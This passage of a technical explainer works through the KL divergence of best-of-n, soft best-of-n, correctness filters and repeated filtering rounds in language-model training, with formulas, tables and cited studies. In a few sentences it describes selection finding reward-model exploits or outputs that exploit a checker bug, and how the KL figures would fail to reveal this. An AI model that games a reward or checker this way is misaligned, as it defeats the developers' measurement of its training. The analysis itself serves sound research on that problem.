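Mroueh's argument also works for other measures of distance. With the base policy as the first argument of the KL, the upper bound is n − 1 − log n, which for n = 64 is 58.8 nats instead of 3.17. The argument also covers the *Rényi divergences*, a family that includes KL and whose order sets how much weight large density ratios get. For n = 64 without ties, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 3.47 nats. As the order increases, the divergence approaches log 64, or 4.16, which is the log of the maximum density ratio.

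### When the gap is large enough to matter

The formula is usually accurate for long, varied outputs. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that if no output has a base probability above δ, the gap between the formula and the true KL is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 64 and δ at one in a million, this bound is about 0.008 nats.

The more precise version of this bound replaces δ with the probability that two independent draws are identical, which makes the bound four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n draws. A developer can estimate that number by counting these pairs in the batches that best-of-n has already sampled. If different texts can get the same score, the count should be of pairs with equal scores instead, since those are ties too.

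The bound on the gap between the formula and the true KL can be very loose. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outputs, each with its own score. At n = 10, the bound on the gap is 1.8 nats, which is more than the formula's entire value of 1.40, but the true gap is about 0.0004. At n = 100, the formula gives 3.62 nats and the true KL is 3.57. The formula is far off only when n is well above the number of outputs. At n = 1,000, it gives 5.91, while the true KL has levelled off at log 100, or 4.60.

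For large n, the gap between the formula and the true KL depends mainly on ε, the base probability of the top-scoring output. That output has the largest density ratio, (1 − (1−ε)^n)/ε, which is less than 1/ε. The KL is an average of log density ratios, so it can't exceed log(1/ε), no matter how large n is. The formula grows without limit, so once n·ε is large, the gap is close to log(n·ε) − 1 and keeps growing with n. If several outputs share the top score, ε is their total probability.

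Between these extremes, the true KL may rise in steps. In one example from the paper, the best of five outputs has a probability of one in ten thousand, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, best-of-n has almost certainly found the best of the four common outputs but probably not the rare one, and the KL is 1.41 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. Around n = 10,000 the rare output starts to appear regularly, and by n = 100,000 the KL has risen to 9.21. The formula rises smoothly throughout, so if the rare output were an exploit in the reward model, the formula would not show when best-of-n began to find it.

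The paper also reports results for four prompts on an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B at temperature 1: the capital of France, the function of a computer motherboard, three tips for staying healthy, and rewriting a sentence about rain as a yes/no question. For the two prompts where the top-scoring response was likely, including the one about France, the formula was a loose bound even at n ≈ 20. For example, if the top-scoring response to such a prompt had a base probability of 60%, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model couldn't exceed log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, while the formula gives 2.05 at n = 20.

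These results show that the problem can occur with a real model, but not how often it does. The paper describes the four prompts as cherry-picked. The first run scored each response by its own log-probability under the model, so the winner was by design one of the most repeatable responses, which makes ties as likely as possible. A second run, which scored shorter responses higher, showed similar trends. Computing the exact KL would have required listing every possible response, which wasn't feasible, so the paper compared the formula with a tighter upper bound that used 100 samples per prompt.

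### Correct/incorrect scores

A correctness check produces ties constantly, because it has only two scores to give. If the pass rate is p, best-of-n returns a correct answer unless all n draws are wrong, so the probability of a correct answer rises from p to

q = 1 − (1−p)^n

When several draws are correct, we can assume that the system picks one of them at random or simply takes the first. The correct answers then keep their original proportions, as do the incorrect ones, and the exact KL has only two terms:

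KL(new‖base) = q · log(q/p) + (1−q) · log((1−q)/(1−p))

For p = 0.1 and n = 4, q is 0.344. Correct answers become 3.4 times as common and wrong ones 0.73 times as common. The KL is 0.344 × log 3.44 + 0.656 × log 0.729, or 0.217 nats. The table compares this value with the KL for other pass rates and values of n, and for the strict filter.

| Pass rate p | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 | Strict correctness filter |
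|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.272 | 1.498 | 4.605 |
| 0.1 | 0.217 | 1.416 | 2.291 | 2.303 |
| 0.5 | 0.459 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Formula | 0.636 | 1.835 | 3.175 | |

The KL of the strict filter is highest on the hardest problems, but the KL of best-of-n is low on very hard problems, where usually none of the n samples is correct and it returns a wrong answer. It is also low on very easy problems, where there is little to improve. For n = 4 the KL peaks at about 0.48 nats, at a pass rate near 0.4, so with a correctness check it never exceeds about three quarters of the formula's value. At p = 0.9, the formula gives six times the actual KL for best-of-4 and thirty times the actual KL for best-of-64.

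The figures also depend on what the system does when all n answers are wrong. Best-of-n as defined here still returns one of them. Many training pipelines would instead discard the whole batch, keeping an answer only if it is correct. Such a pipeline is a strict filter even if its documentation calls it best-of-n, and its KL on a prompt that yields an answer is log(1/p), where p is the pass rate. With a 1% pass rate and n = 4, the KL is 0.025 nats for best-of-n and 4.6 nats for the strict filter.

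Scores with only a few grades behave similarly. If a judge marks answers from 1 to 10 and gives 30% of them a 10, the KL can't exceed log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, however large n is. The exact KL is the sum over grades of (b^n − a^n) · log((b^n − a^n)/(b − a)), where b is the share of the base policy's outputs at or below a grade and a is the share strictly below it. Both shares can be estimated from a sample of grades, without the probability of any text.

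### Estimating the KL when outputs repeat

If the scores are fine-grained but the model often repeats itself, the developer needs some way to account for the repeats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proposes an estimator that uses the base probability ε of the winning output. With m = (1−ε)^n, the probability that this output doesn't appear in n draws at all, the estimate is

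m · (log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n) + (1−m) · log((1−m)/ε)

This expression treats the winner as the best possible output, gives it a segment of length ε, and assumes that outputs below it never tie. When ε is tiny, m is close to 1 and the estimate is almost the same as log n − (n−1)/n. When n·ε is large, m is close to 0 and the estimate is close to log(1/ε). For the coin at n = 4, the estimate is 0.499 nats, the true value is 0.459, and the old formula gives 0.636. At n = 10, the estimate is 0.687, the true value is 0.685, and the old formula gives 1.403.

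The paper proves that the expression is an upper bound on the KL if ε is the probability of the best possible output. But a developer who has drawn n samples doesn't know whether a better output exists. The practical version therefore uses the probability of the best output among the n samples and averages the estimate over many runs. The paper conjectures, without proof, that this average is still an upper bound. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests found no exception.

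A developer who needs a guarantee can use a simpler estimate, log((1−m)/ε), whose average over the winners is a proven upper bound. For rare outputs, this estimate is close to log n, which is too high by nearly (n−1)/n. The smaller of this average and the formula is also a proven upper bound, and it is at least as tight as the formula.

A single estimate can be far off if the winner's probability varies a lot between runs, as in the five-output example, where most runs miss the rare best output. The conjectured estimator always lies between zero and the formula's value, so its standard deviation is at most half that value. For n = 64, averaging 100 runs gives a standard error of at most 0.16 nats.

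Both estimators require the base policy's probability for the complete winning text. A developer who runs the model can compute this by summing the token log-probabilities at the sampling temperature, but an interface that returns only text doesn't provide it. The estimators also don't detect ties between different texts. If a maths problem has thousands of correct solutions, each one is rare, so at n = 4 the first estimator returns nearly 0.636 nats even when the pass rate is 0.9 and the true KL is 0.105. The calculation by grade is better for scores with only a few values.

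### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n replaces the strict choice of the top scorer with a weighted lottery. It draws n outputs with scores r₁ to rₙ and returns the i-th one with probability

λᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / (exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(rₙ/β))

A smaller β again means stronger selection. When β is close to zero, this is ordinary best-of-n. When β is very large, it returns one of the n outputs at random, which is the same as sampling from the base policy. For a fixed β, its output distribution approaches the reward-weighted target from the previous section as n grows.

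The lottery is meant to limit the damage from an unreliable reward model. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* on responses from OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and used another language model to judge the true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell when n was large, and the lottery reduced the decline.

If all scores lie between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues prove that

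KL(new‖base) ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−R/β)) )

The right-hand side is the log of the density ratio in the most extreme case, where an output scores R and the other n−1 samples all score 0, so it also bounds the log of the maximum ratio. It is a crude measure of KL because it depends only on n, β and the range of scores. It is the same whether the base policy produces the high-scoring outputs often or almost never. As β approaches zero, it becomes log n, which is looser than the best-of-n formula by (n−1)/n.

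Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, offer a better measure that requires only the lottery weights. For each batch of n outputs, calculate

log n − H(λ), where H(λ) = −Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ

H(λ) is the entropy of the weights. The estimate is 0 when the weights are equal, because the scores then have no influence on the choice, and log n when one output has all the weight. For four outputs with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1.39 − 0.94 = 0.45 nats. The calculation doesn't use text probabilities, so it works with models that return only text. It also doesn't require the scores to have a known range.

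The average of this estimate over many batches is an upper bound on the KL of soft best-of-n. Phan and colleagues also prove that, for every n, this average exceeds the KL of the reward-weighted target by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. A numerical search suggests that the tightest such bound is nearer 0.15 nats. Soft best-of-n approaches this target as n grows, but at small n its KL may be well below the target's, so the estimate isn't guaranteed to be within 0.69 nats of the actual KL.

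This difference appears when the estimator is applied to ordinary best-of-n. If the scores never tie, the winner has all the weight in every batch and the estimate is log n, so the old formula is tighter by up to one nat. With a correctness check, the correct answers share the weight equally. A batch with c correct answers gives log(n/c), and a batch with none gives 0. At a pass rate of 0.5 and n = 16, the average is about 0.73 nats, close to the true 0.69 and far below the formula's 1.84. At n = 4 the average is 0.68, slightly worse than the formula's 0.64. Both are upper bounds, so a developer can calculate both and report the smaller.

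Phan and colleagues also give a lower bound. They take an output that soft best-of-n has returned, put it into many fresh batches with n−1 new draws each, and average its probability of winning. Multiplying this average by n estimates the output's density ratio. Averaging the log of that ratio estimate over many returned outputs gives a KL estimate that is, on average, no higher than the true KL. It converges to the true KL as the numbers of fresh batches and returned outputs grow.

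They checked the upper bound on a model with eight possible outputs, where they could calculate the KL exactly. The estimate stayed close to the exact value whether the high scores went to common or rare outputs, while the bound from Aminian and colleagues didn't change between those cases. In a second test, with distributions over 1,000 points, averaging 16 batches was enough for a reliable upper bound, and averaging 64 came very close to the estimator's true average. Both tests used artificial distributions, so these batch counts are only a starting point for language models.

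## Averaging over prompts and adding up over rounds

The same filter on the same dataset has several correct KL values, depending on how the developer averages over prompts. For example, the base policy might solve an easy prompt 90% of the time and an equally common hard prompt 10% of the time. If the developer samples 100 answers to each and keeps the correct ones, 90 answers remain for the easy prompt and 10 for the hard one.

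The pipeline kept 100 of 200 answers, so its acceptance rate is 0.5 and its KL is log(1/0.5), or 0.693 nats. This is the *pooled KL*, the KL divergence of the whole kept dataset, prompts and outputs together, from the unfiltered one. Computed separately, the KLs for the two prompts are 0.105 and 2.303 nats, and their plain average is 1.204 nats. Averaging over the kept answers instead, 90% of which belong to the easy prompt, gives 0.325 nats.

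### Splitting the pooled KL

The pooled KL treats each prompt and its output as a single item. The probability of such a pair is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the output given the prompt, so the log of its density ratio is a sum of two logs. Averaging that sum over the kept pairs gives

pooled KL = KL(kept prompts‖original prompts) + average over kept data of KL(kept outputs‖base outputs)

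This is the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) states for any pair of joint distributions. In the example, the prompts went from an even split to 90% and 10%. That shift has a KL of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats, which is the difference between 0.693 and 0.325. So more than half of the pooled KL comes from the dataset having more easy prompts, and the rest comes from better answers.

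The plain average of 1.204 exceeds the pooled KL by 0.511 nats. This gap is also a KL between the two prompt mixes, but with the original mix first. For a filter that keeps every correct answer, the pooled KL therefore lies between the other two figures, and all three are equal only if every prompt has the same pass rate.

| Figure | Value (nats) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled KL | 0.693 | How far is the training set from an unfiltered one? |
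| Average over original prompts | 1.204 | How far would the model move on a typical prompt if it learned every target distribution exactly? |
| Average over kept data | 0.325 | How hard did the filter select the typical training example, given its prompt? |

The average over original prompts is the one to compare with reinforcement learning, because *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* and most of the literature define the KL between two policies that way. In this example, a developer who knows only that half of the samples passed and reports that the model will move 0.69 nats understates the distance by over 40%.

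Best-of-n avoids the problem because it keeps one output for every prompt, so the prompt mix doesn't change and the three figures are equal. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) points out that if scores never tie, the KL is the same constant on every prompt, so the choice of prompts doesn't affect the average either.

In real datasets the shift over prompts can be large. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined part of MetaMathQA, a public set of synthetic maths solutions made by rejection sampling. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most original problems, but after filtering it supplied only 10.5% of the solutions, and 51.1% of its problems had no new solution.

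The way a developer averages also determines what training optimizes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* contrasts ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average pass rate, with maximum likelihood, which maximizes the average log pass rate. The pooled KL of a correctness filter is minus the log of the average pass rate, and the KL averaged over the original prompts is minus the average log pass rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the objective depends on how correct answers are collected and their updates combined. Summing the updates from all correct answers raises the average pass rate. Sampling each prompt until it has a fixed number of correct answers, then averaging within the prompt, raises the average log pass rate. The second procedure gives the hard prompt nine times as much weight relative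 to the easy one.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm, since a flexible enough model trained to the optimum would answer everything correctly under either objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that its approximation to the log objective beat standard methods on every task tested. These views are compatible because real training stops well short of the optimum, and how an objective weights prompts affects which ones improve by that point.

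### Prompts with no correct answer

Suppose the dataset also has a third prompt, as common as the others, that the base policy never solves. The filter has no target distribution on this prompt and log(1/0) is undefined, so the average over original prompts is undefined. The pooled KL is still finite, because a third of all samples now pass, which gives log 3, or 1.099 nats. The kept data is the same as before, so the average over it is still 0.325 nats. The remaining 0.774 nats come from the shift in the distribution over prompts, which now includes losing the third prompt.

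After 100 failures, the developer doesn't know whether the pass rate is zero or just very low. The average over original prompts is 3.1 nats if the rate is one in a thousand and 5.4 nats if it is one in a million, while the pooled KL is 1.10 nats in both cases. The per-prompt average thus depends most on the prompts whose pass rates are hardest to estimate from the samples. A workable compromise is to average over the solved prompts and report how many there were, for example "1.20 nats, over 67% of prompts". Without the percentage, a pipeline that samples more looks as though it selects more strongly, because it solves more of the hard prompts and includes them in the average.

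*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for maths. In an example setting, the pipeline makes 2 attempts at every problem, 10 more at those it hasn't answered correctly, and 100 more at those still unsolved. For a problem with a 1% pass rate, the extra attempts raise the chance of at least one correct answer from 2% to 68%.

### Caps, equal counts and duplicates

Many pipelines limit how many outputs they keep per prompt, often to stop easy prompts from dominating. Tong and colleagues tested two stronger remedies. One collects the same number of correct answers for every problem (40 in their dataset). The other collects them in proportion to the failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest problems. Applied to the two-prompt example, such rules give the following results:

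| Rule | Easy prompt's share of kept data | Shift over prompts | Average over kept data | Pooled KL | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct answer | 90% | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 2 |
| Draw 4 per prompt, keep one correct answer at random | 74% | 0.124 | 0.668 | 0.792 | 5.1 |
| Same number of correct answers per prompt | 50% | 0 | 1.204 | 1.204 | 10 |
| Correct answers in proportion to failure rate | 10% | 0.368 | 2.083 | 2.451 | 18 |

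Restoring the original prompt mix increases the pooled KL because it raises the share of answers to the hard prompt, which are heavily selected. Rebalancing can still be worthwhile. Tong and colleagues found that models trained on their rebalanced datasets did better on average across six maths benchmarks than models trained on a plainly filtered set of similar size. But the increase matters to anyone who relies on the base policy's record, because a rare type of answer to the hard prompt can become 10 or 18 times as common in the training data, instead of twice as common.

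*SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains agents to search the web, also drops the easiest questions. It runs each question four times, drops questions where none or all of the runs succeed, and keeps one successful run for each of the rest. In the two-prompt example, both prompts have the same chance of being kept, about 34%. If the successful run were picked at random, the pooled KL would again be 1.204 nats. *SlimSearcher* instead picks the most efficient successful run, which adds selection among the correct ones.

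Removing duplicates also changes the prompt mix. Suppose the 90 correct answers to the easy prompt are 10 copies each of 9 different texts, and the 10 correct answers to the hard prompt are all different. Removing duplicates leaves 9 answers to the easy prompt and 10 to the hard one. The shift over prompts almost disappears, but if every batch has these counts, the pooled KL rises from 0.693 to 1.263 nats and the maximum ratio from 2 to 10.5.

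### A limit from the fraction kept

The 1/α limit on the maximum ratio also applies to whole datasets. If a rule only discards samples from the base policy and keeps a fraction f of them, no kind of output is more than 1/f times as common in the kept dataset as in the raw one.

The proof is by counting. Suppose m of the N raw samples have some property, such as exploiting a bug in the checker. At most m of the f·N kept samples can have it, so their share of the kept data is at most m/(f·N), which is 1/f times their original share. This holds however the rule works, whether it uses thresholds, caps, duplicate removal, rankings across the whole dataset, or a person deleting whatever they dislike. Replacing the counts with expected counts shows that the density ratio is also at most 1/f, so the pooled KL is at most log(1/f).

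In the example with four draws per prompt and one correct answer kept, the pipeline keeps 16.8% of its samples, so the limit is 5.95, while the true maximum ratio is 5.1. The duplicate filter keeps 19 of 200 answers, and its maximum ratio equals its limit of 10.5. A rule that keeps the best K of M outputs for each prompt also reaches its limit if scores never tie, because the formula that Anil and colleagues derive for this rule then gives the top-scoring outputs a ratio of M/K.

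The limit compares the kept data with the raw samples, so it can be misleading if some prompts got more samples than others. To collect equal numbers of correct answers, the developer has to draw nine times as many answers to the hard prompt. The pipeline then keeps 18% of its samples, which gives a limit of 5.6, but the table lists a maximum ratio of 10. The limit is lower because it is relative to a raw pool in which 90% of the samples answer the hard prompt. To get a limit relative to the original prompt mix, the developer can count every prompt as if it had received as many draws as the most heavily sampled one. That lowers the kept fraction to 10% and gives the correct limit of 10.

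The limit also fails when the pipeline adds anything that the base policy didn't write. In one experiment in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) supplied a reference solution for each problem that the model had failed to solve. This improved the results, but the base policy may have had almost no chance of writing those solutions, so their density ratios could be very large.

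### Several rounds with a perfect student

Many methods repeat the cycle of sampling, filtering and training, using the student from each round as the base policy for the next. The arithmetic is simplest if each student exactly reproduces its target distribution on every prompt.

Repeating the same correctness filter then adds no KL. The student is always correct after the first round, so the second filter has an acceptance rate of 1 and a KL of 0. On a problem with an original pass rate of 25%, the total is 1.39 nats after one round and still 1.39 after ten.

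This works only if the developer does the calculation prompt by prompt. In the two-prompt example, the first round's pooled KL is 0.693. In the second round the student answers each prompt 100 times and all 200 answers pass, yet the pooled KL from the original unfiltered data rises to 1.204. The student learned which outputs to give for each prompt, not how often each prompt appears, so the shift towards easy prompts vanished when the second round began, leaving the new dataset evenly split between the prompts. The kept fractions, 50% and 100%, are misleading in the same way. A developer would conclude from them that no output has become more than twice as common, but correct answers to the hard prompt have become ten times as common.

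On a single prompt, the KL divergences from successive threshold filters add up exactly. Suppose the first round keeps the top half of the outputs and the second round raises the cut-off so that a fifth of the student's outputs pass. The final student produces only the top tenth of the original outputs, so the total KL is log 10, which equals log 2 + log 5. The second acceptance rate must be measured on the student's own outputs. The base policy's outputs pass the higher cut-off 10% of the time, so using that rate would add log 10 to log 2 and count the first round twice. For the same reason, when a pipeline applies a rising series of cut-offs to one fixed batch, as ReST does between sampling steps, only the last cut-off contributes to the KL for that batch.

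### Why best-of-n rounds add up to more than their sum

Three rounds of best-of-4 give the same distribution as one round of best-of-64, because the best of several outputs, each already the best of several, is the best of them all. Sessa and colleagues base their iterative training method on this property. If scores never tie, one round of best-of-4 has a KL of 0.636 nats, and three rounds have a total KL of 3.175 nats, which is more than the 1.909 nats obtained by adding the rounds separately.

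The density ratios show where the extra KL comes from. Let F again be an output's score quantile under the original base policy. The first round multiplies the output's probability by 4F³. Under the first student, the output's score quantile is F⁴, the probability that four draws from the base policy all score no higher. The second round therefore multiplies its probability by 4(F⁴)³, or 4F¹², and the third by 4F⁴⁸. The product is 64F⁶³, which is the density ratio of best-of-64.

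| Round | Density ratio against the previous model | Average log ratio over that round's outputs | Average log ratio over the final outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4F³ | 0.636 | 1.339 |
| 2 | 4F¹² | 0.636 | 1.199 |
| 3 | 4F⁴⁸ | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| Total | 64F⁶³ | 1.909 | 3.175 |

The log ratios add up across rounds, but the total KL averages all of them over the final student's outputs. The first round's KL averages its log ratio over the first student's outputs, many of which later rounds reject. The outputs that survive all three rounds are the ones the first round upweighted most. Threshold filters don't have this problem because their density ratio is the same for every output they keep, so the average is the same whichever of those outputs it covers.

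The gap can be wider with a correctness check. Starting from a pass rate of 10%, three rounds of best-of-4 have KLs of 0.217, 0.468 and 0.198 nats. These sum to 0.883 nats, while the KL of the final distribution from the original one is 2.291 nats.

The sum can also be too high. Suppose half of a model's answers are long. The first round keeps every long answer and a third of the short ones, and the second keeps every short answer and a third of the long ones. The final student is back at the original distribution, so the total KL is zero, but the two rounds have KLs of 0.131 and 0.144 nats. The sum of the KLs between successive rounds therefore isn't an estimate of the total, or a bound on it in either direction. KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which would make the sum at least as large as the total.

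Maximum ratios, by contrast, can be multiplied across rounds to give an upper bound. If the first round makes an output at most 4 times as likely and the second at most 4 times as likely again, the two together make it at most 16 times as likely. For each prompt, the sum of the logs of the rounds' maximum ratios is therefore an upper bound on the log of the total maximum ratio, and so also on the total KL. For three rounds of best-of-4, the bound is 3 × log 4, or 4.16 nats. This equals the log of the total maximum ratio and is about one nat higher than the total KL.

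Rényi divergences, the family that runs from KL to the log of the maximum ratio, offer a tighter bound. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017), which uses them to measure privacy loss, notes that they fail the triangle inequality but satisfy a weaker version that combines different orders. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) gives a special case in which the total KL is at most twice the KL of the last step plus the order-2 divergence of everything before it. For three rounds of best-of-4, the bound is 2 × 0.636 plus 2.111 for best-of-16, or 3.38 nats, against the true 3.17. To use it, the developer needs the order-2 divergence of the earlier rounds combined, which is rarely available without a formula like the one for best-of-n.

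The direct solution is to measure each student against the original model. Sessa and colleagues did this on a summarization task, comparing repeated rounds of best-of-2 and best-of-4 with single runs that targeted best-of-4 to best-of-16. The repeated and single runs had essentially the same trade-off between reward quantile and KL from the original model. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports the KL of its successive models from the base model. One of its steps trains a new model to imitate a stronger teacher while staying closer to the base. On competition maths, one such model scored 71.1 against the teacher's 73.8, with a quarter of the teacher's KL from the base. Adding up the KL from each round would not show this reduction, because the sum can never decrease.

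Some methods pull the model back towards the original in every round. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) analyses repeated best-of-n with and without this pull. Without it, the model ends up producing only outputs with the top score. With it, each new model is a weighted geometric mixture of the best-of-n distribution, the current model and the original one, and the process settles at a limit that depends on the strength of the pull, β. If scores never tie and β is above 1, solving the paper's condition for the limit gives best-of-m with m = β/(β−1). At β = 2 the limit is best-of-2, which has a KL divergence of 0.193 nats from the original model, whether each round uses best-of-4 or best-of-64.

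### Imperfect students and changing scorers

Repeating a correctness filter has a nonzero KL when the student misses the first round's target, as real students do. Suppose the first round raises the pass rate on a problem from 25% to 60% instead of 100%, and the correct answers keep their original proportions. The second filter then has a KL of log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. Its target distribution is the same as the first filter's, which is 1.39 nats from the base policy. Adding the KLs of the two filters gives 1.90, which is too high. Adding the student's actual KL of 0.27 to the second filter's 0.51 gives 0.78, which is too low.

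The maximum ratios still multiply correctly in this case. The student makes correct answers 2.4 times as common and the second filter makes them 1.67 times as common, for a total of 4. But the 2.4 was measured on the student and is not a property of the first filter. A student can pick up behaviors that the filter didn't select for, and the filter's maximum ratio doesn't limit those.

Ding and colleagues report that the imbalance between easy and hard maths problems grew over successive rounds, until solutions to the hard ones had almost disappeared. Perfect students would instead solve every problem that had at least one correct answer in the training data, so the imbalance among those problems would vanish after one round. In the two-prompt example, the imbalance would grow only if the hard prompt's pass rate fell, or rose by a smaller factor than the easy prompt's, which can rise by at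 most 11%.

Answers to a single prompt can also become less varied. In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, for nine rounds on competition maths problems, keeping only answers with the right final result. The share of distinct equations among the correct answers fell sharply. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that produces more correct answers per batch will repeat itself more often. But the chance of finding several different correct answers in a fixed number of samples also fell, after an initial rise. If the model had learned the filtered distribution exactly in every round, it would have kept the original mix of correct answers, so this decline suggests a shift that the filter's KL doesn't include.

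The best-of-64 result also requires the same scorer in every round. For two rounds of best-of-4 with perfect students and no ties, the total depends on how the two scorers are related:

| Second scorer | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Same as the first | 1.835 |
| Unrelated to the first | 1.273 |
| Exact reverse of the first | 0.460 |

Each round has a KL of 0.636 in all three cases, but adding the rounds gives the correct total only when the scorers are unrelated. A reward model retrained between rounds is probably somewhere between "same" and "unrelated", so the total is likely to exceed the sum. The upper bound from the maximum ratios, log 16 or 2.77 nats, holds for any second scorer.

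Changing the sampling temperature between rounds also shifts the output distribution. The method Zeng and colleagues propose chooses a new temperature and reward threshold for every round. Even a perfect student no longer follows the distribution it was trained to match when it is sampled at a different temperature. This shift happens before the next round's filtering, so it doesn't appear in any round's acceptance rate.

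## Measuring the trained model as well as the filter

A filter's KL measures how far the training data is from the base policy, but a student trained on that data may end up much closer to the base policy or much farther from it. On the maths problem with a 25% pass rate, the strict filter has a KL of 1.39 nats. A student that solves the problem 60% of the time is 0.27 nats from the base policy, while a student that memorizes the kept solutions can be nearly 100 nats away.

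### Why the student misses the target

If training stops early or uses a low learning rate, the student ends up between the base policy and the target, and its KL is smaller than the filter's. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on their own correct answers and measured how much the models forgot. A low learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then fell short on the task it was learning, even after more passes through the data.

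Repeated training on a small dataset can make the student's KL larger than the filter's. Suppose the 25 kept solutions are all different and about 200 tokens long, and the base policy gives each a probability of e^−100 (half a nat per token). The target distribution covers every correct solution the base policy could write, but a student that has memorized the dataset writes only these 25, each 4% of the time. Its KL is log(0.04/e^−100), or 97 nats, although it passes the filter as often as the target does.

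The trained model can also change on prompts that never went through the filter. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own correct answers to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver builds an equation from given numbers. The model's average accuracy on other tasks fell by 25 percentage points.

The intended change, however, may not carry over to new prompts. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) sampled five responses per prompt from Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model, and kept one at random only if a safety classifier passed all five. Although every response in the training data had passed the classifier, the trained model did no better on separate safety benchmarks. Its average rate of harmful responses and needless refusals was 21.3%, compared with 19.6% before training. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes this rule only 3% of the time, so the kept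 data came mostly from prompts that the model already answered safely and had little to learn from.

### What fine-tuning minimizes

Fine-tuning on kept outputs lowers the average of −log student(y) over the target distribution. This loss has two parts:

−Σ target(y) · log student(y) = H(target) + KL(target‖student)

Training can't change H(target), the entropy of the target distribution, so minimizing the loss means minimizing KL(target‖student), which measures how far the student still is from the target. The figure to report is KL(student‖base), which measures how far the student has moved from the base model.

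For the maths problem, suppose the student keeps the original mix of correct answers and the original mix of wrong ones:

| Student's pass rate | KL(target‖student) | Fall in loss since the start | KL(student‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.28 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The fall in loss is easy to read off a training log, but it can overstate or understate how far the student has moved. At a 60% pass rate, it is more than three times the true KL, because it averages the log ratio over the target's outputs, which are all correct, while 40% of the student's outputs are still wrong. With memorization, it understates the KL instead, because the loss on held-out solutions can rise while the student's KL keeps growing.

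Kruszewski and colleagues consider reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and a KL penalty of strength β. This training minimizes a divergence in the other order, KL(student‖soft target), where the soft target is the reward-weighted distribution from the section on threshold filters. At β = 0.05, the odds of a correct answer are about 485 million times higher under the soft target than under the base policy. So on any problem the base policy solves reasonably often, reinforcement learning and filtered fine-tuning have almost the same ideal endpoint. If the trained models have very different KLs, the difference probably comes from how each method approaches that endpoint.

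### Estimating the student's KL

The direct measurement takes three steps:

1. Sample outputs from the student on a fixed set of prompts.
2. Compute the log-probability of each complete output under the student and under the base policy, by summing over its tokens, including the one that ends the output.
3. Subtract the base policy's figure from the student's to get the log ratio ℓ, and average ℓ over the outputs.

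The expected value of this average is exactly KL(student‖base). A single ℓ is negative whenever the base policy is more likely than the student to write that output. Dropping the negative values, or setting them to zero, would make the estimate too high.

Two other formulas use the same ℓ and are often less noisy. Reinforcement-learning code often calls the three estimators k1, k2 and k3. The table applies them to the maths problem for two students, one right 60% of the time and the other 99.9%, treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the only two outputs.

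| Estimator | Value for one output | 60% student: average (standard deviation) | 99.9% student: usual result from 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ℓ | 0.274 (0.737) | 1.385 |
| k2 | ℓ²/2 | 0.309 (0.091) | 0.960 |
| k3 | e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | 0.274 (0.022) | 0.636 |
| True KL | | 0.274 | 1.377 |

For the 60% student, k3 is clearly the best. Its extra term, e^(−ℓ) − 1, cancels most of the noise and averages to zero over the student's outputs, so it does not change the expected value. But for the 99.9% student, the term averages to zero only because of the one output in a thousand that is wrong, where e^(−ℓ) is 750. About nine in ten batches of 100 outputs contain no wrong answer, and in those batches k3 gives less than half the true KL. k1 is therefore safer than k3 on whole outputs when the student has learned a strict filter well. k2 is accurate only when the log ratios are small.

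Language models also allow a less noisy calculation. At each position in an output sampled from the student, a developer can compute the KL between the two models' complete next-token distributions, then sum over positions. By the chain rule, the average of these sums is the KL over whole sequences. This removes the noise from sampling each next token, but not the noise from sampling the text before it. Lee and colleagues use the same token-level divergence as a training loss for one of their comparison models. A developer who has only the probabilities of the sampled tokens can apply k3 to each token and sum the results. Working token by token keeps most of the probability ratios close to 1.

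### Length, sampling settings and prompts

The KL divergence should be summed over the tokens in each output, not averaged per token. A small shift of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 400 tokens, which is more than the strict filter's 1.39 nats. Cutting outputs off at a length limit before scoring them also lowers the figure, because it leaves out any shift after the cut.

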